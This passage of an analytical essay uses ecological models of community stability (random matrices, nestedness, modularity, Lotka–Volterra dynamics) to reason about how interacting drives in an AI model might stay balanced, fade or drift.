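Whether the resource drive is a mutualist depends on how the other drives respond to success. If acting on curiosity reinforces it, extra computing time makes curiosity stronger, and stronger curiosity in turn strengthens the drive for computing time. But if curiosity is satiable, extra computing time lets the assistant answer its question, and curiosity subsides. Then a is negative while b is still positive, and the agent is stable with any number of drives around the hub. A resource drive is therefore most dangerous in an agent whose other drives are unbounded.

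Ecologists have studied hubs of this kind in networks of plants and pollinators, which often have a pattern called *nestedness*. *Nestedness in complex networks* (Mariani, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a pattern in which parts with few partners tend to interact with a subset of the partners of better-connected parts. For example, a specialist bee visits a few of the flowers that a generalist bee visits. An agent's drives would be nested if gaining resources served every drive, while narrower instrumental drives, such as getting access to a particular database, each served only a few of them.

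Allesina and Tang found that nestedness makes mutualistic communities less stable, contrary to what many ecologists believed. With the same figures as before, the largest mostly stable size fell from 16 species to 9, because the generalists receive far more total support than an average species. Splitting the species into two groups, with interactions only between the groups, made no real difference. Nestedness may still help more species coexist by reducing competition among them, since coexistence and local stability are separate questions.

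### Do many weak links help?

In the models so far, the interaction strengths either follow a bell curve or are identical. In real ecosystems, most interactions are weak and a few are strong, and ecologists have disagreed about whether this pattern makes them more stable.

In 1998, McCann, Hastings and Huxel used models of small food webs to argue that weak interactions can make a system more stable. A predator that depends heavily on one prey tends to produce booms and busts. It multiplies, nearly wipes out its prey, starves, and lets the prey recover. A second prey can make these swings smaller if the predator eats it only lightly and it competes poorly with the first. The second prey flourishes when the first is scarce, so the predator eats more of the second and less of the first just when the first most needs relief.

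By analogy, suppose exploring arouses so much caution that an assistant is reckless some weeks and timid in others. A mild secondary outlet for caution, such as proofreading, might reduce these swings. When there was little exploring left to restrain, caution would go into proofreading, and curiosity could recover sooner.

Allesina and Tang reached a different conclusion. A preponderance of weak interactions made predator–prey webs less stable, made competition, mutualism and mixtures of the two more stable, and had no effect on random webs. Their formulas give these limits for the earlier example, with σ at 0.5 throughout:

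| Distribution of strengths | Average size of an effect | Predator–prey | Random | Half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all the same size | 0.50 | no limit | 40 | 10 |
| spread evenly | 0.43 | 640 | 40 | 13 |
| bell curve | 0.40 | 302 | 40 | 14 |
| almost all very weak, a few very strong | near 0 | near 40 | 40 | near 40 |

This happens because σ measures the typical square of an effect, which gives little information about how many effects are weak. Four effects of size 0.5 and one of size 2 have the same σ as five effects of size 1, because the squares add up to 5 in both groups. But in the first group, a strong effect will usually be paired with a weak one, which moves the correlation τ between paired effects towards zero. This removes both the benefit of opposite signs and the harm of matching ones.

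The two results are compatible because the studies held different things fixed. Allesina and Tang kept σ the same, so every weak link had to be offset by a stronger one elsewhere. McCann and colleagues added a weak link to a strong one without strengthening anything. They also studied large swings in a model with a particular structure, while Allesina and Tang studied recovery from small disturbances. Halving the strength of every interaction in an agent would halve σ and quadruple the limit for all three types in the table. Weakening some links would do harm only if it made others stronger.

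Gellner and McCann (2016), in *Consistent role of weak and strong interactions*, found another condition behind the result for predators and prey. They gradually increased the average strength of the interactions in simulations of large food webs. If the predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on its predator were equal in size on average, stronger interactions always made the web more stable. If they were unequal, stronger interactions first stabilised the web and then destabilised it, as they do in models with a single predator and prey. The effects are normally unequal, since predators usually have less total mass than their prey.

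Effects of +1 and −3 are the sum of an equal and opposite pair, +2 and −2, and a matching pair, −1 and −1. Equality matters because only the equal and opposite part is harmless at any strength. The matching part is mutual suppression, and it grows in proportion to the effects. Doubling them to +2 and −6 raises the suppression to −2, which is stronger than a self-limitation of 1. Each pair of drives is still stable alone, because the product of its effects is negative. But a large agent in which every two drives interacted like this, with the direction varying at random, would be unstable.

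There is no obvious reason for an AI's drives to affect each other equally. One bad mistake might raise caution a lot, while caution reduces exploring only a little. Making checks stronger could therefore stop helping at some point.

*No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* found that more complex food webs were no less stable than simple ones. It attributes this to a combination of negatively correlated pairs and a pattern of many weak interactions and a few strong ones near the bottom of the web. The pattern of strengths probably matters more in real food webs than in May's theory because the theory describes infinitely large systems. Allesina and Tang had earlier suggested that weak links might offset the destabilizing effect of a realistic food web's uneven structure, even if each is destabilizing on its own.

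### Sharing a fixed amount of influence

Almost every limit so far comes from holding the strength of each effect constant while adding drives. An arbiter could instead make each effect weaker as drives are added, for example by giving each drive a share of the agent's time in proportion to its strength. With ten equal drives, each gets 10%. If one drive strengthens by a tenth, every other share falls to 9.90%, a relative loss of about 1%. With 100 drives, the same change reduces each of the other shares by only about 0.1%. The effect of one drive on another shrinks roughly as 1/n.

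If the total effect on each drive stays fixed, adding drives can make the agent more stable, the reverse of what May's limit suggests. Suppose the sizes of the effects on each drive add up to 4, shared equally among the other n − 1 drives, with random signs. Then σ is 4/(n − 1), and σ√n falls as n grows. It is 1.5 with 9 drives, about 1 with 18 and 0.5 with 65. With a self-limitation of 1, the agent is therefore unstable with 9 drives but stable with 65.

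The same total influence has different results if the signs follow a pattern. If all the drives suppress one another, each effect is −4/(n − 1), and the agent is stable with six or more drives. If they all support one another, each drive still receives a total support of 4 when they all rise together, so the agent is unstable at every size. Dividing the influence among more drives therefore doesn't stabilize an agent whose drives all support one another. Such an agent is stable only if the total is below the self-limitation, and Gershgorin's theorem then guarantees stability however the influence is divided.

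It also isn't clear that total interaction strength stays fixed in practice. Ecologists have made a similar assumption about species, reasoning that an animal with more partners has less time for each. *Effects of Mixing Interaction Types on Ecological Community Stability* (2013) tested this on 21 networks of mutualistic species and found that species with more partners had stronger interactions on average, whereas fixed effort would make them weaker. An earlier finding that mixing mutualistic and antagonistic interactions stabilises a community disappeared without the assumption. An AI's caution might similarly affect many other drives, and each of them strongly.

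Another objection is that this kind of stability comes from removing the interactions. *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (Al-Hiyasat, Swartz et al., 2026) points out that when interactions shrink as 1/n, species in a rich community affect one another far less than they limit themselves. Such weak interactions conflict with direct measurements of microbes. They could also be undesirable in an AI, because the agent would be stable but its caution would barely restrain its curiosity.

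Al-Hiyasat and colleagues found another way for strong competitors to coexist. In their model, the same species live in many separate patches, growth rates fluctuate independently in each patch, and some individuals migrate. In one set of simulations, 512 species suppressed each other about twice as strongly, on average, as each limited itself. Nearly all died out when the fluctuations were weak, but all survived when the fluctuations were strong enough. With slow migration, fluctuations of around 10% were enough. Coexistence required both migration and fluctuations. The number of patches limits how many species can coexist, and 16 patches could support on the order of 100.

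The closest equivalent might be many copies of an assistant that work for different users and occasionally pool what they have learned. A drive that disappeared from one copy could return from another where it had remained strong. The drives would then persist without local stability, since their balance within each copy would keep changing.

### A model in which more competitors help

Interactions can also weaken without an arbiter. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, described competing populations by

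dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ^α − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ^β xⱼ^γ

Here α determines how a population's growth depends on its size, β how its suppression depends on its own size, and γ how that suppression depends on the size of its competitors. If α is greater than β, adding populations eventually destabilises the system, as in May's result. If β is greater than α, the system needs a minimum number of populations to be stable, but there is no maximum.

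When n drives suppress one another equally, with α = 1, β = 1.1 and γ = 1, the total suppression of each drive equals its growth at equilibrium. In the interaction matrix at that point, each drive limits itself with a strength of β − α = 0.1, and each of the others suppresses it with a strength of 1/(n − 1). By the rule for uniform competition, the agent is stable if 0.1 is greater than 1/(n − 1), so it needs at least 12 drives to be stable.

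More competitors make every drive weaker, and a weak drive has less effect on the rest. The drives share a fixed amount of suppression, much as they shared the agent's time under the arbiter. Mazzarisi and Smerlak found the same pattern in simulations of 100 populations with irregular interactions. The model covers only competition, and it requires that the suppression of a drive increase more than proportionally as the drive grows. An arbiter that penalised whichever drive was dominant might have this effect.

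But the model may protect weak drives too well. *Unpacking sublinear growth* (Aguadé-Gorgorió, Lajaaiti and colleagues, 2025) examined a closely related model in which a population of size N grows at a rate proportional to N^(3/4). Its growth per individual is then proportional to N^(−1/4), so a population at a ten-thousandth of its former size would grow ten times as fast per individual. Because this rate rises without limit as N approaches zero, competition can never drive the population extinct.

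When Aguadé-Gorgorió and colleagues made species die out below a population of two, adding species still made the remaining ones more stable, but many species disappeared. In an AI, a drive that almost never influences behaviour gets few chances to be reinforced, so it seems unlikely to recover quickly. An agent could become more locally stable as a developer adds drives, partly because some drives have vanished.

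### Small errors in many places

Even if all the drives survive, a larger agent may depend more on getting its interactions right. In *Stability of large systems*, Harold Hastings (not the Hastings who worked with McCann) argues that MacArthur and May were both right in a sense. If interaction strengths scale down reasonably as a system becomes more complex, it becomes better able to return to equilibrium but less structurally stable.

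The example with a fixed total of 4 shows one way this could happen, though Hastings may have had a different mechanism in mind. The random interactions leave a margin of about 0.17 before the agent becomes unstable with 25 drives, and about 0.8 with 400. If a software update adds a small amount ε to every interaction, all the drives support one another slightly more. They can then rise together in a pattern with an eigenvalue of about −1 + nε. This makes the agent unstable when ε exceeds 0.04 with 25 drives, or 0.0025 with 400.

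The agent with 400 drives recovers faster from a disturbance to its drives than the agent with 25, but it tolerates much less change in how they interact. Whether this makes it more fragile in practice depends on how updates change the interactions. A typical interaction in the larger agent is also much weaker, and in both agents ε reaches the limit at about a quarter of the typical strength. If updates change interactions by a fixed proportion, the two agents are therefore about equally robust. But if updates change them by a fixed amount, the larger agent could pass every test of recovery and still fail after a small, uniform change that the smaller one would survive.

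## Drives grouped into modules

In most of the examples so far, any drive could affect any other. A developer could instead arrange an agent's drives in *modules*, groups whose members interact much more with each other than with drives outside the group. Curiosity and a taste for hard problems might form one module, and helpfulness and a liking for praise another. If instability in one module hardly affects the others, an agent with many drives might be about as stable as one with a few.

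The idea of grouping interacting parts into modules is as old as May's criterion. According to *Complex Systems in Ecology* (Akjouj, Barbier and colleagues, 2022), May thought nature had to use "devious strategies" to keep diverse ecosystems in a stable equilibrium. One candidate strategy was to arrange species in blocks, and May gave a worked example.

### Three blocks of four

May used figures from Gardner and Ashby's simulations. A random system of 12 species with 15% connectance had almost no chance of being stable. If the species formed three separate blocks of four, each with 45% connectance, the whole system was stable 35% of the time.

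May's own criterion predicts no difference between these systems because it depends on nC, which is 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 for the undivided system and 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 for each block. With Gardner and Ashby's values, both arrangements are past the stability limit, since σ√(nC) is about 0.77 in each case and the average self-limitation is only 0.55.

The gain comes from the small size of the blocks. The threshold is sharp only in large systems. A block of four has few interactions, and they may happen to be weak or to have helpful signs, so a block that is past the limit is still often stable. If three independent blocks are all stable 35% of the time, each must be stable about 70% of the time, since 0.7³ is about 0.34. (The blocks also have slightly fewer links. A connectance of 45% gives about 16 of the 36 possible links within blocks, while 15% gives about 20 of the 132 possible links in the undivided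 system.)

This advantage shrinks as modules are added, because every one of them has to be stable:

| Separate modules of four | Drives | Chance that all are stable | Average number of unstable modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 70% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 3% | 3 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.1% | 6 |

Separate modules keep instability from spreading to other modules, but they don't remove the limit on size. An agent with ten such modules almost always has at least one that is unstable, but on average seven of the ten still return to balance. In an undivided random system, a growing pattern usually involves every drive.

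Modules also make an agent easier to repair. A developer who tested each module alone and retrained only those that failed would train about 14 modules to get ten stable ones. A developer who could only retrain the whole agent would need about 33 attempts, each training all ten modules, for a total of about 330.

The economist Herbert Simon (1962) made a similar argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a parable about two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption undoes only a few parts' work. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. The true ratio is nearer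 2,000, because Simon counts only five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts reach the full ten. Simon concluded that complex things are far more likely to form if they are made from stable pieces, which would explain why nature contains so many things built this way.

### Nearly separate modules

The modules in a useful agent would rarely be completely separate. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in a few hours, but takes days to even out between rooms.

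Each subsystem behaves almost independently over a short period, but over a long one it depends on the others through only a summary of their state. In a building, for example, that summary could be each room's average temperature, which a single thermometer can measure once the temperature within the room has evened out.

Drives can behave in the same way. Suppose curiosity and a taste for hard problems strengthen each other by 0.9, and so do helpfulness and a liking for praise. Every drive has a self-limitation of 1 and strengthens both drives in the other module by a small amount ε. The eigenvalues are

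−1.9, −1.9, −0.1 − 2ε and −0.1 + 2ε

The two values of −1.9 correspond to differences between drives in the same module, which halve in about 0.4 units of time. The other two correspond to whole modules rising or falling, and with ε at 0.02, the slower of these patterns takes about 12 units to halve. A rise in curiosity therefore spreads through its own module almost at once, and after that two numbers, one for each module, describe the agent well.

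In the example, even weak links between modules can also make the agent unstable. This happens when ε exceeds 0.05, one-eighteenth the strength of the links within a module. Each module recovers at a rate of only 0.1 by itself, so weak support from other modules is enough to cancel its recovery. If the drives within a module strengthened each other by 0.5 instead of 0.9, the agent would tolerate an ε of up to 0.25. A developer should therefore compare the links between modules with the slowest recovery rate within a module, rather than with the strength of its internal links.

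Simon thinks nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, but he admits they are a tiny share of all conceivable systems. It isn't obvious that training would produce them. If an AI's drives largely follow one broad pattern, as the effects in Ong and colleagues' steering experiments did, the drives are probably not close to separate.

### The same links, rearranged

A fairer test of modules keeps the number and strength of the links the same and changes only where they go. Ecologists disagreed about the outcome for decades. Simulations published in 1979 and 1999 contradicted May's suggestion, but later work found that modules help species persist. In *Modularity and stability in ecological communities* (2016), Grilli, Rogers and Allesina worked out how modules affect local stability in a system divided into two groups.

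They measured *modularity*, Q, as the number of links within groups minus the number expected by chance, divided by the total number of links. With two equal groups, half the links would fall within groups by chance, so a system with 80% of its links within groups has a Q of 0.3. They then compared how much self-limitation each system needed to be stable with how much it needed when the same interactions were scattered at random. Their simulations used 1,000 species and a connectance of 0.2.

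If the interactions average zero and the groups are equal in size, modularity doesn't affect stability because, as in May's example, halving the number of species in a group and doubling its connectance leaves their product, nC, unchanged. Unequal groups make the system less stable than no groups would. If one group holds three quarters of the species and all links are within groups, that group's nC is 20% higher than in the undivided system, so the system needs about 10% more self-limitation to remain stable.

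Modularity helps modestly when the groups are about equal in size and the interactions are negative on average, as they would be among drives that compete for time. With an average effect of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, Grilli and colleagues' formulas imply that separating the groups completely reduces the self-limitation needed for stability by about 9%. If the two effects in each pair have a correlation of −0.75, the reduction is about 16%. Some of the irregularity in a random system comes from not knowing which species interact, and dividing them into groups removes part of that irregularity.

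When the interactions are positive on average, groups of equal size have no effect on stability and groups of unequal size reduce it. The larger group again has more links per species, so a rise shared by its species grows faster.

Grilli and colleagues found a much larger effect when they instead put links only between the groups. With the same 1,000 species and an average effect of −1, each species competes with about 200 species in the opposite group and none in its own. If one group rises and the other falls, each rising species is suppressed less by about 200 others. This system needs about seven times as much self-limitation as one with the same links scattered at random.

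In an agent, this arrangement would consist of two opposed groups of drives. For example, every exploratory drive might suppress every careful one, and vice versa, while drives in the same group don't affect each other. The agent would tend to swing fully to one side, as with the single pair of curiosity and caution in Ashby's example, but with a whole group of drives pushing in each direction. A developer who wanted to balance boldness and care might produce this arrangement by accident.

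Even the modest benefit of modules depends on the rest of the network's structure. When Grilli and colleagues gave each species a size and let it eat only smaller ones, as in many food webs, the benefit almost disappeared. They conclude that no network structure is stabilising in itself, because a structure's effect depends on the strengths and signs of the interactions. Castro, Adl and colleagues (2021) also consider structure and strength together in *Local stability properties of complex, species-rich soil food webs*, warning that disrupting a soil food web's functional groups and its pattern of interaction strengths would destabilise it.

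### Spreading harm and spreading help

The type of interaction can reverse the effect of modules on stability. In *Stability of Ecological Communities and the Architecture of Mutualistic and Trophic Networks*, Thébault and Fontaine (2010) simulated about 7,200 networks of plants and animals. The animals ate the plants in some networks, while in others the two helped each other, as plants and pollinators do. They measured persistence (the share of species that survived) and resilience (how quickly the community returned to equilibrium after a disturbance).

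Modularity made the feeding networks more resilient but lowered persistence in the mutualistic ones. Extinctions left the feeding networks more modular than at the start and the mutualistic networks less modular.

The difference probably arises because sharing a partner harms insects that eat plants but helps pollinators. Two insects that eat the same plant harm each other by making it scarcer, and module boundaries stop this harm from spreading along a chain of shared plants. Pollinators that visit the same plant help each other by keeping it abundant, so the boundaries limit how far that benefit spreads. Thébault and Fontaine estimated that extra links in mutualistic networks increased persistence mainly by reducing modularity. On a standardised scale, the effect of connectance through reduced modularity was 0.43, compared with a direct effect of 0.07.

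Thébault and Fontaine then examined 34 real pollination networks and 23 networks of plant-eating insects. The plant-eater networks were more modular, as the simulations predicted, but they also had fewer links, which tends to raise modularity by itself. When the researchers compared each network with random ones in which each species had about as many partners as in the real network, the difference in modularity was no longer statistically significant.

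Some of these results conflict with random matrix theory. In Thébault and Fontaine's simulations, extra species and links made mutualistic communities more stable, whereas Allesina and Tang found that mutualism sharply limited the size of a stable system. One likely reason is that Thébault and Fontaine simulated populations that could grow, shrink and die out until they reached an equilibrium. Allesina and Tang filled in the interaction matrix directly, so their interactions could not adjust.

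By analogy, modules should be most useful where drives compete for something they share. If curiosity and thoroughness both use up the time allowed for a task, a surge in one leaves less time for the other, and separate time budgets would prevent that. But if two drives both benefit from the user's trust, separating them could leave each with less support. An agent's drives probably include both kinds of relationship. Ecologists have found that when feeding and pollination networks are joined into one, as they are in nature, the effects of modularity seen in each network alone no longer hold.

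### Four needs in a grid world

Artificial agents allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can give the same needs to an agent with modules and to one without them. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built a small grid world with four resources, each concentrated around a different point. An agent had four needs, each with a set point of 5. The level of a need rose when the agent moved to a place with the matching resource and fell by 0.004 at every step. Each agent started in the middle of the grid with every level at 0.5 and had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn. It could see the nine squares around it and its own four levels.

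One agent used a single *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. Its reward was the reduction in its overall distance from the four set points, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The other agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one need. These modules are smaller than an ecologist's because each contains a single drive. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that best suited the single network and used it for both agents.

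The modular agent had an arbiter that combined four sets of estimates into one move by adding them up. Suppose the network for food values north at 3, east at 2 and south at 0, while the network for water values them at 0, 2 and 3. The agent goes east because it has the highest total, 4, although neither network ranks east first.

Agents of this kind usually need many random moves early on to learn what their actions do. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this exploratory period from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better with more exploration. With almost no exploration, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks. When the modular agent goes to find water, its food network also learns about a part of the world that it would not have led the agent to. The modular agent also reached its set points sooner, while the single network overshot them at first.

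The test most relevant to stability used 50 agents of each type. From step 15,000, halfway through the agents' lives, Dulberg and colleagues held the level of the fourth need at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agents kept the other three needs steady, but the single networks lost control of them and showed no clear recovery.

The reward formula may explain much of this failure. In the study, the single agent's distance from its set points was

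D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is one need's deviation. Suppose the first need is off by 1 and the others are at their set points. Correcting the first need lowers D from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. But if the fourth need is stuck 15 above its set point, D is already about 225, and the same correction lowers it by only about 0.002. One frozen need therefore makes it about 450 times less rewarding to look after another. In the modular agent, the network for the first need still earns 1. The network for the frozen need earns nothing whatever the agent does, so its estimates should level out and stop influencing the total.

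This explanation is an inference from the published formula. To test it, researchers could train a single-network agent on the sum of the four separate rewards. If that agent also stayed steady, the benefit would come from separating the rewards, and separate networks would be unnecessary.

### More needs

Dulberg and colleagues predicted that the advantages of modules would grow with the number of drives. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, a 2023 follow-up in *PNAS*, tested this in a variety of environments. The modular agents "scaled gracefully" as the number of conflicting needs increased, keeping all of them near their set points. They were also robust to changes in the environment. The researchers attribute both results to the exploration that modules produce and to a more efficient representation of the problem.

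If an agent distinguishes ten levels of each need, four needs have 10,000 possible combinations and eight have 100 million. A single network has to learn what to do across all of these combinations. Eight learners that each attend to one need have only 80 levels to learn about in total. This advantage is smaller when every network receives the levels of all the needs as input, as in the 2022 study, because each network first has to learn which ones to ignore.

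This is some of the most encouraging evidence for agents with many drives. Modules might also remedy the failure that Pihlakas and Kuriakose observed, in which language models that could regulate one level lost control of two. But the experiments compared two architectures with the same number of needs at each size, so they show that modules make additional needs easier to handle, not that having more needs makes an agent more stable. They also measured the levels of the needs, such as how much food the agent had, and an agent could keep these steady while the strengths of its drives changed.

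### One body and one arbiter

In the 2022 study, no need directly affected another, because only the matching resource could raise a need's level. The needs still competed over where the agent stood, since its water level fell while it was on the food.

This competition was probably mild. With the published settings, the richest spot for each resource supplied about 0.16 per step, 40 times the rate at which each need's level fell, so the agent could meet four needs in about a tenth of its time, plus travel. With 40 such needs, it would have no time left to move between resources, and some levels would have to fall however well the networks were separated. Modules in an AI that does one thing at a time face the same constraint.

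The arbiter also connects the modules. When it adds up their estimates, a network with larger estimates has more influence. If the food network's estimates were ten times as large as the others', it would decide almost every move, even with no direct link to the other networks. The set points guarded against this. For a single need, D is the square of the deviation, so an improvement of 0.1 brings about four times as much reward when the need is off by 4 as when it is off by 1. A neglected need therefore gained influence until the agent attended to it.

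An unbounded drive could outweigh the others until they were badly neglected, and separating the networks would not prevent this. Fixing a need at 20 tested what happens when a drive has nothing left to gain. A drive that is never satisfied would be a harder test for this arbiter.

Adding up estimates has another weakness. In standard Q-learning, each network estimates future reward as if its own top-rated move will be taken at every later step, although the arbiter may select a different one. Networks can therefore give high values to moves that begin plans the agent will never complete. This had little effect in the grid world, where a reward two steps further away counted for only a quarter as much, but it could have a large effect on an agent that plans over days.

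Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a more complex arbiter might do better, such as another learning agent that adjusts the weight of each drive. This could correct a dominant drive, but it would also add a part that changes with experience and interacts with every module. Simon made an exception for something similar in economics. Most industries interact strongly with only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so an economy falls slightly short of being nearly decomposable. A learning arbiter that gave more weight to whichever drives had recently succeeded would strengthen all of them at once when the agent was doing well, much like a resource drive that serves every other drive. A developer who tested each module separately would miss this problem.

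### A check on the wrong side of the boundary

Isolation also blocks useful influences. In the earlier pair, curiosity has a diagonal entry of +0.05, and only caution, with a self-limitation of 1, holds it back. If curiosity raises caution by k and caution lowers curiosity by k, the pair is stable only if k² exceeds 0.05, so k must exceed about 0.22. If a developer puts the two drives in separate modules and reduces k to 0.1, each surge of curiosity keeps growing. The modules that support each other in the earlier example needed links weaker than 0.05, so no single strength is right for every link between modules.

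Letting one strong caution drive act on every module stabilizes the system if only one drive is unbounded, but it can fail if two are. Suppose curiosity and a drive to acquire resources both have diagonal entries of +0.05, sit in separate modules, and interact with the caution drive in the same way. If both rise together, caution rises and brings them down. But if curiosity rises while the resource drive falls by the same amount, their effects on caution cancel. Caution then stays at its usual level, and the difference between the two drives grows at a rate of 0.05 however large k is.

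Giving the two drives different growth rates doesn't help, because some combination of them still grows, at a rate between theirs. A shared check can control the total strength of several unbounded drives but not the balance among them. Controlling the balance would require every drive, except possibly one, to have its own limit, such as a set point or a separate form of caution within its module.

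## What happens past the limit, in theory and in living communities

A positive eigenvalue shows that an agent's drives will leave their balance, but not where they will go.

Some drives may fade to zero while the rest settle into a new balance. The agent has lost a value, though it may look calmer. There may also be several possible balances, so two identical assistants could end up with different priorities because one made a serious mistake in its first week. Or the drives may never settle, and the assistant's priorities keep shifting even though nothing around it has changed. These outcomes can also combine, for example when some drives disappear and the others keep fluctuating.

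### Drives that have to stay above zero

To follow populations far from equilibrium, ecologists often use the *generalised Lotka–Volterra equations*:

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(1 − αᵢ₁N₁ − αᵢ₂N₂ − … − αᵢₙNₙ)

Here Nᵢ is the size of population i, as a share of the size it would reach alone, and αᵢⱼ is how strongly population j suppresses population i. Each population suppresses itself with a strength of 1, and a negative αᵢⱼ means j helps i. Applying the equations to drives, with N as a drive's strength, is an inference from ecology.

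If every drive is present at equilibrium, the bracket must be zero for each drive. This gives n linear equations, which usually have exactly one solution, but that solution may include negative strengths. An equilibrium is *feasible* only if every strength is positive.

Suppose thrift suppresses curiosity with a strength of 0.5, and curiosity suppresses thrift with a strength of 0.8. Solving for the equilibrium gives curiosity a level of 0.83 and thrift a level of 0.33, so both drives persist. If curiosity's effect on thrift rises to 1.2, the solution becomes 1.25 and −0.5, which is impossible because a drive can't have a negative level. Instead, thrift fades to zero and curiosity settles at 1. The eigenvalues there are −1 and −0.2, both negative, so the agent with only curiosity left is locally stable.

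A weak drive also recovers slowly. In these equations, a drive's self-limitation at equilibrium equals its strength, so a drive with a strength of 0.05 returns towards its usual level at a rate of only 0.05.

As an agent gains drives, feasibility can fail long before stability does. For the earlier agent with random interactions, the limit under May's criterion was 32 drives. Under the Lotka–Volterra equations, each drive's equilibrium strength is 1 minus a random sum of effects from the others. The variance of these strengths is about s²/(1 − s²), where s² is nCσ². If the strengths roughly follow a bell curve, the weakest drive typically has a strength of 0.6 in an agent with four drives, 0.2 with eight, and close to zero with ten. The agent would start to lose drives at about a third of the size at which it becomes unstable under May's criterion.

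Losing drives leaves fewer to interact, which delays the instability. For competing species, the supplement to *Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms* gives a boundary that the physicist Guy Bunin derived in 2017. A large random community loses stability when

√S × (standard deviation of α) / (1 − average α) = √2

where S is the number of species at the start. By then, only half of them survive. If the strengths of suppression are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the boundary is at about 33 species, of which 16 or so remain. This is May's criterion again, applied to the survivors. Their irregular effects on one another have a combined strength of 0.173 × √16.3, or about 0.7, which equals the self-limitation of 1 minus the average suppression of 0.3.

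### Dependence on history, and endless rotation

When competition is strong, only the drive that starts ahead remains. If curiosity and caution suppress each other with a strength of 1.5, the agent can end with curiosity at 1 and caution at zero, or the reverse. Both outcomes have eigenvalues of −1 and −0.5, so both are locally stable. A developer who examined one finished agent would see no sign that the other outcome had been possible.

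A brief disturbance can then have permanent effects if it is large enough to change which drive leads. *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability* describes such shifts in the human microbiome, where even antibiotics may not reverse a change to an unhealthy state.

Three drives can also dominate in turn. Suppose curiosity suppresses thrift, thrift suppresses caution and caution suppresses curiosity, each with a strength of 2, and each reverse effect has a strength of 0.5. The three drives can balance at 0.29 each, but this balance is unstable, with eigenvalues of about +0.07 ± 0.37i. While curiosity dominates, thrift shrinks and caution grows. Caution then displaces curiosity, thrift displaces caution, and curiosity displaces thrift.

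In the pure equations, each drive dominates for about twice as long as the one before it, and the other two fall closer to zero each time. A small constant inflow into every drive would turn this into a regular cycle. Without that inflow, a drive could become so weak while the others dominate that it never recovers. An assistant like this might be thrifty for weeks and then abruptly become exploratory without any outside cause.

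### An explosion of equilibria

With many drives, listing the possible outcomes one by one soon becomes hopeless. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2015), in *A Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition*, instead worked out how many equilibria a large random system has on average. Their equations are

dxᵢ/dt = −μxᵢ + fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ)

where μ is the self-limitation and each fᵢ is a smooth random function of the whole system's state. Near any equilibrium, this reduces to May's linear model. Everything depends on the ratio m = μ/(σ√n), where σ is again the typical strength of an interaction. May's criterion says that an equilibrium is stable if m is above 1.

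Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko proved that the average number of equilibria approaches one when m is above 1 and n is large. When m is below 1, the number grows exponentially with n, as e^(nΣ) times a constant, where

Σ = ½(m² − 1) − ln m

If the interactions are independent, as in May's model, the constant is √2. The formula then gives these averages, though it is only approximate for a system as small as ten parts:

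| m | Equilibria with 10 parts | Equilibria with 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 37,000 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 90 trillion |

Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko expected the vast majority of these equilibria to be unstable, but they did not prove it for general systems. More is known about systems that climb or descend a single function, as an agent's drives would if they all increased one utility function. Only a tiny share of the equilibria in these systems are stable, but the number of stable ones still grows exponentially. The danger for such an agent is that where it settles will depend on its history, not that it will never settle. When the interactions don't follow a single function, stable equilibria may be too rare to find.

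Drives can change very little for a while as they pass close to an unstable equilibrium, because all their rates of change are near zero there. An agent could therefore keep the same priorities through a month of testing and then drift away from them. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko similarly expect long relaxation times beyond the threshold.

Their model is deliberately simple, and its parts can take negative values, so it doesn't cover the loss of a drive. But a quite different model of a neural network has nearly the same exponential growth close to its threshold, which suggests that the growth doesn't depend on the details of the model.

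### Interactions that change over time

The interactions between an AI's drives may also change as it learns. *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?* finds that random changes in the interactions make a system more stable.

In the model, the strength of each interaction wanders randomly around zero and gradually loses any relation to its earlier value. After a time τ, the correlation has fallen to 37%. At every moment the interactions look like one of May's random matrices, with the same disc of eigenvalues. With a self-limitation of 1, the system stays stable as long as σ√(nC) is below R, the smallest positive solution of

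J′₂τ(2τR) = 0

where J is a Bessel function, a standard wave-like function, and the prime marks its slope. R is always above 1, so the limit is always higher than May's. For the earlier agent, it works out as follows, with τ measured in units of the time in which an isolated drive's deviation falls to 37%:

| τ | Limit on σ√(nC) | Largest stable number of drives |
|---|---|---|
| interactions never change | 1 | 32 |
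| 10 | 1.11 | 39 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 108 |

Beyond May's limit, some patterns of disturbance are growing at any instant. But the patterns that grow change as the interactions change, so a growing disturbance starts to shrink before it becomes large.

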